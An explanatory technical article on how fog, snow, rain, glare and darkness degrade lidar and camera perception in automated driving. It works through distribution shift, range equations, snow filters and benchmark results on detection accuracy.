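# What weather-related failures in driving perception reveal about distribution shift

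## How a driving system sees, and what distribution shift means

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in place of a person, for all or part of a journey. Its perception component turns sensor signals into a description of the road, the objects on it and the free space between them. Engineers train a neural network to do this rather than writing rules, adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network's outputs match labelled examples of streets. Most of those examples come from ordinary weather. Fog, snow, rain, glare and standing water change what the sensors deliver, so the network has to work on signals unlike the ones it learned from. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It can affect any learned system, but shift caused by weather is unusually easy to measure, because researchers can measure fog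 density and snowfall rate, and there is a definite answer to whether a pedestrian is behind the fog.

### From the sensor to the brake

A car is travelling at 30 miles per hour on a wet street after dark when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead.

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction, so it can tell a red traffic light from a green one. But a single image doesn't measure distance directly, and at night the camera depends on street lamps and headlights. Lidar supplies its own light by firing laser pulses, and it measures distance by timing their echoes. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away, and together the echoes form a cloud of points in the shape of the scene. Radar does much the same with radio waves, in cars usually near 77 GHz, and also measures speed directly, because a moving object shifts the frequency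 of the echo. Its picture is coarser than lidar's, but its waves pass through fog that scatters laser light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using lidar for geometry, cameras for meaning, and radar for velocity and poor visibility, along with a detailed stored map. Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities, and Electrek reports that its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

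The next step is sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the scene. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's software places objects in three dimensions by matching each lidar distance to the camera pixels that show the same spot. The output is a list of objects. For the pedestrian, a typical detector would produce a box at a certain position, the label "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers must choose a score below which the car ignores a detection. A high threshold may make the car ignore a person in a dark coat against dark asphalt, while a low one makes it brake for the reflection of a headlamp in a puddle.

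A single detection gives the pedestrian's position but not their direction. Tracking software links detections from successive moments into a path, which shows that the pedestrian is walking into the lane. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which another network predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory for the car, which a separate validation layer then checks.

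The car keeps moving while all of this happens. At 30 miles per hour it covers 13.4 metres each second. If it can brake at 7 m/s² on dry asphalt, it needs about 13 metres to stop; at 4.5 m/s², a plausible figure for a slick wet street, it needs about 20. The wet street leaves 10 metres, or three quarters of a second, for everything between the first echo and the brake, so a car that detects the pedestrian one second late cannot stop in time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a similar case at the same speed, in which a moderately obscured stop sign was detected so late and with such uncertainty that the car might not have stopped in time. In another of its experiments, the confidence score fluctuated over time, which makes tracking harder because an object's path is hard to extend when detections are missing.

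Some companies combine these stages. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A Waymo executive told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim, and according to Understanding AI, both sides exaggerate the gap, since Waymo also trains its modules together. For weather failures, the design matters mostly to whoever investigates afterwards. If the system produces an intermediate list of objects, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian is on it. Without that list, the engineer may see only a bad trajectory. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that degraded perception can affect planning,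 so that the planned motion differs from the motion the vehicle then makes.

### Two scores for perception

Most weather experiments score only perception, not later steps such as braking. Average precision (AP) is a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. Suppose a test set holds four pedestrians and a detector reports five boxes. Sorted from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, where "right" means that a box overlaps a real pedestrian by a set amount. Going down the list, we record the share of boxes so far that are right each time the detector finds another pedestrian, which gives 1 of 1, 2 of 2 and 3 of 4. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which counts as zero. AP is the average of the four values, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 69 on the 0-to-100 scale. If fog cuts the list to right, wrong, right, the average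 becomes (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4 and AP falls to 42.

Benchmarks differ in the overlap rule and averaging they use to calculate AP. The survey table in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore gives AP as each paper defines it, and an AP of 60 in one paper does not necessarily indicate better performance than an AP of 50 in another. Drops in AP within one experiment are safer to interpret.

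Mean intersection over union (mIoU) suits systems that label every pixel. Each class's score is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these scores. For example, suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and the model labels everything correctly except six pedestrian pixels, which it labels as road. Road scores 90/96, or 94%, and pedestrian scores 4/10, or 40%. The mIoU is 67%, although the model labelled 94% of the pixels correctly. Averaging over classes keeps good results on a large, easy class such as road from hiding poor results on a small class that matters more.

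### What shifts when the weather changes

The input x is the sensor data from one moment, and y is the correct answer, such as "pedestrian at this spot". The training data come from a probability distribution P(x,y), which describes how often each pair of input and answer occurs. The pairs the car encounters on the road come from another distribution, Q(x,y). Distribution shift means that P(x,y) ≠ Q(x,y). *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the same definition with "old" and "new" in place of P and Q.

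A model can perform well on average under P and still perform badly under Q. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 30% in fog, and 1% of the test scenes are foggy. Its overall miss rate is only 2.3%. But weather lasts for minutes, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* observes, so the frames from a single drive are not a random sample of the test scenes. On a commute that is foggy throughout, the detector's miss rate is 30%.

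The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), and the main kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same. Their usual names follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the correct answer for each input stays the same, P(y|x) = Q(y|x). Fog is the standard weather example. It greys out the image, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

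Label shift changes how common each label is, P(y) ≠ Q(y), but not how each kind of object looks, P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Suppose one in five people in the training scenes rides a bicycle, and snow cuts that to one in 25. The odds of meeting a cyclist fall sixfold, from 1:4 to 1:24. If the network rated a blurred figure as equally likely to be a cyclist or a pedestrian, the odds that it is a cyclist should also fall sixfold, from 1:1 to 1:6, or a probability of about 14%. *Shift Happens* describes this correction, which applies Bayes' theorem to the network's output. The correction requires the new proportions, which a car in the first snow of the year may not have.

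Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). For example, when snow covers the lane markings and traffic has worn tyre tracks somewhat to one side of them, the right place to drive moves, even though the car's position on the stored map is the same as in July. *Shift Happens* notes that concept shift is generally hard to adapt to because the link between input and answer has changed in an unknown way.

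Weather does not always fit neatly into these definitions. Whether snow over lane markings counts as concept shift depends on what x contains. If x is the map and the car's position, it is concept shift, because the input is identical and the correct answer has changed. If x includes the camera image, the snow is visible in it, so the input is new and the change is not concept shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) makes the chosen set of features an explicit part of its definition of shift, and the snow example shows why that is useful. Black ice is a clearer case of concept shift, since the camera image may hardly change while the car should brake much earlier.

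Dense fog is also hard to fit into the definition of covariate shift. If the training data contained nothing like it, then P gives such images zero probability, so P(y|x) is undefined for them and can't be compared with Q(y|x). *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) proves this for the general case and calls it a key flaw in existing theory. People can still say that fog doesn't change the correct answer because they know about the street independently of the image, while the network has only the image.

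Real data also mix these kinds of shift. The Shifts Vehicle Motion Prediction Dataset, which *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses, adds rain, sleet and snow to its test portion, along with two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. A drop in performance there could come from the weather or from the unfamiliar cities. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) treats clear weather as in-distribution and strong fog, snow or rain as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data by a stated measure. It acknowledges that natural weather shift is hard to separate from scene content and severity, and its main benchmark leaves out light weather because the boundary was too ambiguous. What counts as OOD in an experiment therefore often depends on where the experimenters set the boundary.

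### Four places where weather can cause failure

The kinds of shift describe the data. To explain what went wrong on a particular street, it helps to return to the pedestrian example and ask which step failed.

The *signal may be lost* when fog absorbs and scatters the light, or slush covers the lens, so that no usable trace of a pedestrian reaches the computer. More training cannot help, because the image is the same whether or not the pedestrian is there. The remedies are physical, such as another kind of sensor or the heating elements and automated cleaning that Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes.

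Perception can also fail when the sensor captures the signal but the model interprets it incorrectly. A person looking at the recording can pick out the pedestrian in the rain, but the network gives the figure a confidence score of 0.2 or labels it a signpost. This is the kind of failure that training on more varied data ought to reduce.

Either fault is worse if it is an *unnoticed error*. A runtime monitor watches the system while it drives and signals when the system's output should not be trusted. Some monitors automatically detect unfamiliar input. If the monitor gives no signal, the car keeps driving at 30 miles per hour while its description of the scene shows an empty road.

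Last, the system may register the hazard but make the *wrong response*. For example, it may detect the pedestrian in time but brake as though the asphalt were dry. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, and adjusts speed and braking when it detects low traction. Perception scores do not measure the car's response, so a detector can earn a perfect AP even if the car fails to stop before the crossing.

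One crash can involve several of these. A caked lens that no monitor reports is both a lost signal and an unnoticed error.

### The operational design domain and who takes over

A manufacturer can also keep a system out of weather it cannot handle. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, place, time and weather conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, gives this definition and includes the example of a cruise control designed for motorways in fair weather. The manufacturer sets the ODD to state where it intends the system to work, which may not match P. For example, a company can list rain in the ODD of a system that has trained on very little of it.

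Weather can also cross the boundary of the ODD while the car is moving. According to SAE International, a sudden change, such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD, because the system determines when conditions call for a fallback. The system therefore has to judge whether visibility is too poor using the sensors that poor visibility affects.

What happens next depends on the level of automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The standard calls these driver support features, though they are commonly called driver assistance. At both levels, a human driver must watch the road the whole time and take over at once when needed, even without an alert. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD but may ask a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds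 after the request. At Level 4 the system is also limited to its ODD but must manage without a person to take over. Level 5 removes the ODD limit. Driverless operation means that nobody on board is a driver or a standby. Waymo places its service at Level 4.

A Level 4 system that cannot continue a trip must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which the standard defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The standard lets the car operate temporarily outside its ODD to reach that state. A robotaxi that ends a trip because of fog may therefore have to find the roadside in the same fog.

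The standard allows the car to stop in its current path. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objects that on this reading almost any stop qualifies and Level 4 loses its meaning. Smith would separate the condition a system can reach from the one it should be expected to reach. The expectation would take account of the vehicle and its surroundings, but not of faults in the driving system itself. If a blizzard has made a narrow road impassable for everyone, a stop in the traffic lane meets the expectation. If snow has blocked only the car's sensors and the shoulder beside it is clear, the same stop is a failure of the driving system, even if it was the safest thing the car could still do.

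## Lidar in fog and falling snow

Fog weakens each lidar pulse on the way to a pedestrian and again on the way back. Droplets near the car also reflect part of the pulse straight into the sensor. This backscatter can hide a pedestrian whose own echo is still strong enough to detect. Falling snow has much the same effects, but its particles are fewer and larger.

### The lidar range equation

For a surface that catches the whole beam, the power P of the echo is

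P = K × ρ × exp(−2aR) / R²

Here R is the distance to the surface and ρ is its reflectivity, about 0.9 for a white test board and 0.05 for a black one. K represents properties of the lidar, such as laser power and lens size. Dividing by R² accounts for the reflected light spreading out on its way back. The factor exp(−2aR) is the share of the light that survives the round trip through the fog, where the extinction coefficient a is the rate per metre at which fog removes light. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of foggy drives, applies the same loss factor.

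The standard measure of fog density is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−a × MOR) equal to 0.05, where a is the attenuation coefficient, gives a ≈ 3/MOR. *FogDrive* classifies fog as light at a visibility of about 165 metres, moderate at 100 and dense at 50.

Suppose a lidar can detect a large surface up to 200 metres away in clear air. In fog with an MOR of 100 metres, a is about 0.03 per metre. The maximum range R is then the distance at which the echo is as strong as one from 200 metres in clear air, so R² exp(2aR) = 200². Taking square roots gives R exp(0.03R) = 200, and trial and error gives R ≈ 48 metres. At an MOR of 50 metres, the range is 31 metres. Ten times the laser power would increase the range from 200 to 632 metres in clear air, but only from 48 to 72 metres in fog with an MOR of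 100 metres.

The calculation assumes that the fog is uniform, that clear air removes no light, that fog weakens the infrared laser as much as it weakens visible light, and that the sensor's noise stays the same. Its least reliable assumption is that echoes from the droplets do not interfere with the measurement.

Even in clear air, lidar detects dark objects only at shorter range. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) describes a Velodyne lidar that can detect a target of 10% reflectivity at up to 50 metres in clear air. In fog with a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres, the lidar equation reduces this to 24 metres, so a pedestrian in a dark coat 30 metres ahead would be out of range.

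### How droplets become points

After each pulse, the sensor records how much light returns over time. In fog, this curve begins with a hump from the nearest droplets, at about 20 nanoseconds for those 3 metres away. The echo from the pedestrian, 30 metres away, is a small bump at 200 nanoseconds. Distance weakens the pedestrian's echo much more than the droplets', because light returning from 30 metres spreads over 100 times the area of light returning from 3 metres.

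Most lidars do not output this curve. A processor inside the sensor finds the peaks and reports one to three of them as points, known as returns. If it keeps only the strongest return and the fog's hump is taller than the pedestrian's bump, it reports a point 3 metres ahead and discards the pedestrian's echo. If it keeps the last return, it reports the pedestrian as long as their echo rises above the noise. Otherwise, the last peak may also come from a droplet. In a simulation, *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) found that false points appeared mostly in open directions, where no solid surface returned a stronger echo. In the densest simulated fog, an object detector reported nonexistent cars and pedestrians near the vehicle.

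Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often fog echoes are stronger than the echo from a real object. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar that saves the whole curve, and released fog from a machine in between. When 40 to 70% of the cars' echo strength survived, the solid surface produced the strongest peak on only 26.4% of the laser rays, and one of the three strongest on 65.8%. When less than 40% survived, the figures fell to 11.6% and 34.9%. In the milder case roughly half the light from the cars still arrived, so most of the failures probably occurred because the fog echoes were stronger. The fog was artificial and covered only a patch in front of the cars, so natural fog may give different percentages.

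### Tests in a fog chamber

The Cerema chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, can hold fog at a chosen density. Bijelic and colleagues, who worked at the carmaker Daimler, tested four lidars from Velodyne and Ibeo there, all with 905-nanometre lasers. They set up a street scene with a parked car, a traffic sign and mannequins of a man, a woman and a child. To find the maximum range, the team moved test boards along the chamber on a pole and recorded the distance of the last visible point on each board.

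With an MOR below 40 metres, the lidars stopped detecting even the 90% reflective board well short of 25 metres. This roughly agrees with the range equation, which predicts a range of 22 metres at an MOR of 40 metres, given that the Velodyne sensors detect a bright target at 120 metres in clear air. The boards became wet and partly mirror-like in the fog, and the team warns that dry ones might have disappeared sooner.

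Bijelic and colleagues also tried to tune the newer Velodyne by hand. Raising the laser power increased its range, but using several returns and adjusting the noise thresholds added only a few metres. Under automatic control, the sensors ran at an average power level of 5 out of 7. The team suspects that bright echoes from nearby droplets kept the power below maximum, because the control software seemed not to raise it after receiving any echo.

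*Testing and Validation of Automotive Point-Cloud Sensors in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Jokela, Kutila and Pyykönen, 2019) used the same chamber, with fixed white (90% reflectivity) and black (5% reflectivity) boards and visibilities from 10 to 50 metres. The table gives the lowest tested visibility, in metres, at which each lidar detected the board.

| Lidar | White, 10.5 m | Black, 10.5 m | White, 15.5 m | Black, 15.5 m | White, 20.5 m | Black, 20.5 m |
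|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepton | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | unclear |
| Ibeo | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | over 30 |
| Ouster | 15 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 | over 30 |
| Velodyne | 15 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 | never |

The Velodyne needed a visibility of 30 metres to detect a black board just over two car lengths away. Cepton's sensor did best, but its distance readings were noisy, and some of its echoes in the last column may have come from smaller boards in front. Both experiments used stationary lidars and short distances, so the results are weak evidence of how lidars perform in light fog at motorway speeds.

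These sensors are now old, and newer processing gets more information from the same light. Scheuble, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Lidar Waveforms are Worth 40x128x33 Words*, replaced the usual peak finder with a neural network that processes the whole curve of returning light from a conventional automotive lidar. This extended the maximum range in fog by up to 17 metres. It takes a lot of computation, but *Towards Real-Time Full-Waveform LiDAR Transformers* (2026) reports a network of this type that runs in real time, more than eight times faster than before. That network was tested only on clear-weather data, so its benefit in fog has not been established.

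### Where falling snow appears

Three winter datasets supply much of the evidence on snow. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC; Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) contains 75 drives recorded around Waterloo, Ontario, 57 of them on snow-covered roads, with boxes marking the cars and pedestrians. CADC grades snowfall by the number of points that a snow filter removes within about 4 metres of the lidar, with "extreme" meaning 750 to 1,500 points. Because the grade measures clutter around the car, it may not match a weather station's reading.

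The Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, is smaller, with 1,828 scans according to *LiSnowNet* (2022). But WADS labels every point, with separate classes for falling snow and snow on the ground. *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset recorded by driving one route repeatedly for a year with a 128-beam lidar, a camera and a radar. According to *PhyMo* (2026), it contains 44 drives near Toronto in sun, rain and snow. Because the route stays the same, researchers can compare a street in July with the same street in a snowstorm.

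*DSOR* (Kurup and Bos, 2021) found that most of the snow points in the WADS dataset were within 20 metres of the lidar. A snowflake is often narrower than the beam, which widens with distance, so a distant flake intercepts a smaller share of the light as well as returning a weaker echo. *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) fitted a curve to simulated rain and snow that gives an average distance of only about 5 metres from the lidar. Even so, in one WADS scan, with snow falling at 1.5 centimetres an hour, the snow points hid two oncoming cars from software that groups neighbouring points into objects.

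Snow that cars throw up from the road can also leave gaps in lidar data. Jokela and colleagues drove 15 to 25 metres behind another car on a snowy airport runway in northern Finland. The Robosense lidar recorded a dense cloud of points around itself. The Velodyne and Ouster sensors recorded almost no snow, but their data had empty regions ahead and behind where the road and the other car should have been. A filter that deletes snow points can't restore the missing ones. Software that treats missing points as free space would classify these regions as open road.

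### Snow on cars and ice on the sensor

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that detection scores rose, rather than fell, as snowfall increased. They drew boxes around the cars in WADS, sorted the scans by the number of snow points, and ran five detectors trained on clear-weather data. Average precision (AP) rose with snowfall for all five. The overall trend was also upward on CADC, though less steady. Deleting the snow points first improved AP on WADS by an average of 6.72, but the upward trend remained. The snow points were therefore hurting detection, but some other factor more than offset their effect as snowfall increased.

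The main difference Yang and Bos found was that cars in heavier snow had more laser points on them. They suggest that a layer of snow makes a car larger and less shiny. Clean paint acts partly as a mirror, so a beam that hits it at an angle bounces away, whereas snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the lidar. A direct test of this hypothesis would scan the same car from the same place with and without snow on it. The result is still a reason for caution about other snow studies. Yang and Bos point to one that pooled datasets from different lidars and reported drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection in heavy snow. Pooling the datasets makes it hard to separate the effect of the snow from the effect of the sensor.

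Snow on the ground also covers lane markings, and ploughs build banks along the road's edges that can change within a day. These changes may cause errors in software that compares the scan with a stored map. However, *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used lidar scans from Finland to estimate the width of a road from its snowbanks when snow hid the markings.

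Snow and ice can also build up on the lidar's window. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists this as a fault that scatters the light, and Jokela and colleagues photographed frozen sensors at temperatures below −15 °C. If the ice lets half the light through, the echo falls to a quarter of its strength, because the pulse passes through the ice twice. By the range equation, this cuts the lidar's range from 200 to 100 metres in clear air and from 48 to 35 metres in the moderate fog. Unlike a falling flake, which blocks a ray only for a moment, ice blocks the same directions in every scan until a heater or wiper removes it.

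### Filters that delete snow

Snow filters delete isolated lidar points, because points from snowflakes are scattered while points from a wall or a car lie close together. But laser rays spread out with distance. With rays 0.2° apart, neighbouring points on a wall are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a filter with a fixed spacing limit would delete the distant wall.

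Dynamic Radius Outlier Removal (DROR) solves this by counting each point's neighbours within a radius that grows with distance. Dynamic Statistical Outlier Removal (DSOR), which Kurup and Bos developed, computes the mean distance d from each point to its k nearest neighbours. Across the whole scan, these values have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The filter keeps a point at range R if

d < (μ + sσ) × r × R

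where the engineer chooses k, s and r. A smaller r deletes more snow and more of everything else.

Recall is the share of snow points that the filter deletes, and precision is the share of deleted points that were snow. Both tests in the table used WADS, and the scores are percentages.

| Filter | Precision, Kurup and Bos | Recall, Kurup and Bos | Precision, Yan and Bengtsson | Recall, Yan and Bengtsson |
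|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | 71.5 | 91.9 | 87 | 87 |
| DSOR | 65.1 | 95.6 | 83 | 93 |
| DDIOR | – | – | 47 | 97 |
| IDSOR | – | – | 91 | 93 |

By the first pair of scores, DSOR deletes 956 of every 1,000 snow points in a scan, along with about 510 points that are not snow. DROR deletes 919 snow points and about 370 others. Some of the extra points may be sensor noise, but Kurup and Bos saw treetops, poles and power lines disappear beyond 20 metres. A person could disappear in the same way, because a distant person's points resemble a few snowflakes when judged by spacing alone. At 80 metres, the WADS lidar's ray spacing would put about five points on someone 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, in rows 70 centimetres apart.

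The other two filters also use brightness. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) found that snowflakes mostly return very weak echoes. Yan and Bengtsson's IDSOR gives brightness more weight near the sensor, where most of the snow is, and relies on spacing farther out, where real objects are faint too. IDSOR has the best scores in the table, but they come from a single sequence with only falling snow. The comparison was also uneven, because the older DDIOR ran with its published settings while the team tuned the others. In a separate test at a Swedish railway crossing with simulated rain, DSOR erased the signal towers completely. *LIORNet* (2026), which presents a learned snow filter, notes that CADC has no labels for snow points. That is one reason these scores rely so heavily on data from Michigan. *LIORNet* adds recordings from South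 Korea, Sweden and Denmark.

It's less clear that a detector needs the filter. Filtering raised AP on WADS but made almost no difference on CADC. Yang and Bos attribute this to the denser snow and higher-resolution lidar in WADS. Training may also have contributed, since their CADC detectors were trained on other winter scenes from that dataset, while the WADS detectors were trained only on clear weather. Filtering can also be too slow to keep up with the sensor. In Kurup and Bos's test, DSOR took 370 milliseconds per scan on a laptop processor, while a typical lidar produces a new scan every 100 milliseconds.

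### Longer wavelengths and frequency-modulated lidar

Some newer lidars use a wavelength of 1550 nanometres instead of about 905. Eye-safety rules allow more laser power at the longer wavelength, and some engineers also hoped it would scatter less. According to Jokela and colleagues, an earlier comparison in the Cerema chamber found no significant difference in returned energy between the two wavelengths, leaving aside the extra power. This is plausible, because fog droplets are mostly larger than either wavelength. *FogDrive* gives their size as 1 to 40 micrometres and treats both kinds of lidar as strongly affected. The remaining advantage is the extra power, which adds little range in fog, as the worked example shows.

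Much longer wavelengths may do better. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) tested a 3 to 3.7 micrometre laser system in a laboratory fog chamber. The system still received a clear signal through mist that weakened a 1064-nanometre beam by a factor of 100,000. A car would need an affordable version that can scan a street.

Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar sends out a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls, and mixes the returning light with a copy of the outgoing beam. The difference in frequency gives both distance and speed. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) states that FMCW lidar degrades only minimally in fog. Its evidence is a picture of a foggy scene beside the scene's point cloud, without a measured fog density or range. Most of the team works for Aeva, which makes these sensors.

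FMCW lidar might suffer less from nearby droplets because of how its signal varies with distance. Piggott, Jiang and colleagues at Waymo (2025), in *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles*, showed that with a narrow, well-focused beam the received signal stays almost constant at first and falls as 1/R² only farther out. Being close would then strengthen a droplet's return much less. Fog or snow would still weaken the signal by the factor exp(−2aR), though, and FMCW lidar has little power to spare even in clear air. The team calculated that, to see a 5% reflective target at 250 metres in clear air, an idealised FMCW lidar needs about 6 watts and a realistic one at least 10 to 20.

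Fog also causes a problem specific to FMCW lidar. The basic version measures one frequency while the beam's frequency rises and another while it falls, then uses the pair to calculate distance and speed. If a ray meets both a patch of fog and a pedestrian, it produces two frequencies during the rise and two during the fall. These can be paired in four ways, two of them false. A third frequency sweep usually resolves the ambiguity but requires more computation. A fair comparison would put pulsed and FMCW lidars on the same car in fog of known density. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), the successor to Boreas, has both types of lidar, according to Narasimhan and colleagues, so at least a side-by-side comparison is possible.

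### What retraining cannot restore

Retraining the perception network can teach it to ignore a cloud of droplets or recognise a car under snow, but not to detect a pedestrian whose echo the lidar's processor discarded or whose points a filter deleted, because the network never receives that data. Engineers can avoid those losses by changing the software that runs before the network, as Scheuble and colleagues did. In the hardest fog of Ikeda and colleagues' test, about 65% of the rays had no object echo among the three strongest peaks. On some of those rays the echo could be recovered from the full curve, but on others the object produced no peak at all.

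The remaining loss is physical. A formula from Piggott and colleagues gives the probability that a single FMCW measurement detects an echo as F^(1/(N+1)), where N is the average number of detected photons in the echo and F is the probability that noise alone crosses the detection threshold. Engineers typically set the threshold for cars so that F is one in a million. If the pedestrian 30 metres away returns an average of 100 detected photons in clear air, the lidar detects the pedestrian 87% of the time. At an MOR of 100 metres, about 17 photons remain and the probability falls to 46%. It falls to 2.5% at an MOR of 50 metres and to 2.6 in a million at an MOR of 25 metres, compared with one in a million when nobody is there.

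At that point the signal is almost entirely lost, and no training can recover it from a single measurement. Adding up measurements would help, but it would take about 4,000 to have an even chance of recovering it. A lidar with the WADS sensor's ray spacing and ten scans a second measures a person 30 metres away about 360 times a second, so it would need about 11 seconds, while the car on the wet street has three quarters of a second.

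## Cameras in fog, rain, snow and darkness

By day, a camera uses light already in the scene. Light from a pedestrian crosses the fog once to reach the camera, while a lidar pulse crosses it twice, so the camera loses less of its signal. But the droplets also scatter daylight into the lens, and a camera cannot use timing to separate that light from the pedestrian's.

### How fog removes contrast

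The usual model of a foggy image treats each pixel as a mixture of the object and the fog in front of it:

observed = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), where t = exp(−a × d)

"Scene" is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, airlight is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object, a is the extinction coefficient from the lidar range equation, and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. As d grows, t shrinks and the pixel approaches the grey of the fog.

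Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for the brightest value the camera can record. A pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.05, the wall just behind it 0.25, and the fog 0.8. At an MOR of 100 metres, a is about 0.03 per metre, so at a distance of 30 metres t is 0.41. The coat then appears as 0.49 and the wall as 0.57. The coat is 80% darker than the wall in clear air, but only 14% darker in this fog. If an ordinary 8-bit camera stores brightness in proportion, the difference between coat and wall shrinks from 51 steps to 21. At 100 metres it would be less than 3 steps, and sensor noise can easily be that large.

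Software that knew the airlight, the fog density and the distance could undo the mixture by subtracting the fog's share and dividing by t. But the division also multiplies the noise, by about 2.5 at 30 metres and by 20 at 100 metres. So the information about nearby objects is mostly still in the image, in a form unfamiliar to the network, while the information about distant objects is lost in the noise.

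The model assumes uniform fog and daylight. At night the airlight comes from headlamps and street lamps, so it varies across the image.

### Water, glare, snow cover and darkness

A raindrop on the lens or windscreen bends light, so the pixels behind it show a blurred view of another part of the scene. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which simulated drops on the windscreen reduced a detector's performance. Spray behind a lorry is more like a patch of dense fog that moves with the traffic. In both cases the rest of the image may stay sharp.

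Glare adds light to the image, but a pixel can't record a value above its maximum. Suppose that maximum is 1, and a pedestrian's coat has a value of 0.05 and the wall 0.25. If a low sun adds 0.7 to both, they become 0.75 and 0.95, and the difference between them is unchanged. If it adds 1, the camera records both as 1, and the pedestrian can't be distinguished from the wall. No software can recover the difference from that image. A shorter exposure might have preserved it, but would have lost detail in the darker parts of the scene. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in conditions that included glare and fog.

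Snow on the ground may leave the photograph sharp, but it hides lane markings and kerbs and makes road, pavement and grass look alike. *Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2022) lists footprints, splashes, mud and reflections from wet ground as further changes. A person can often still work out where the road is from tyre tracks and parked cars, but a network trained in summer may not use these cues.

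In darkness a camera collects few photons, so random variation in their number is larger relative to the signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by 10%. Street lamps and headlights also light the scene unevenly. In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the changes from a clear image correlate across colour channels. The correlation was above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but only about 0.5 for night. They suggest this as one reason their correction method helps least at night.

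### A benchmark of corrupted images

Michaelis and colleagues built a benchmark by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, frost, snow and fog, to existing photographs at five strengths each. Some of the photographs came from Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes in clear weather. Detectors may not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance under unfamiliar conditions. On Cityscapes, the AP of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 36.4 to an average of 12.2. It kept a third of its score there but 60% on a set of simpler photographs, and the team notes that street scenes contain many small objects.

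The amount of change in the pixels was a poor predictor of how much the detector's performance dropped. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but hurts the detector far more than fog, which changes the whole image but preserves its local structure. Ranking weather conditions by how different the images look is therefore unreliable.

Michaelis and colleagues also repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which scrambles textures but mostly preserves shapes. Training on the originals and the repainted copies together raised the average AP under corruption to 17.2 and left the clear-weather score almost unchanged, at 36.3. The team then tested both detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds realistic simulated fog to the same scenes. In the densest fog (a = 0.02 per metre, an MOR of about 150 metres), the standard detector scored 18.7 and the one trained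 with repainted copies scored 26.2. The second detector avoided 42% of the loss without training on any foggy images, so at least that much of the loss can't have been caused by missing information.

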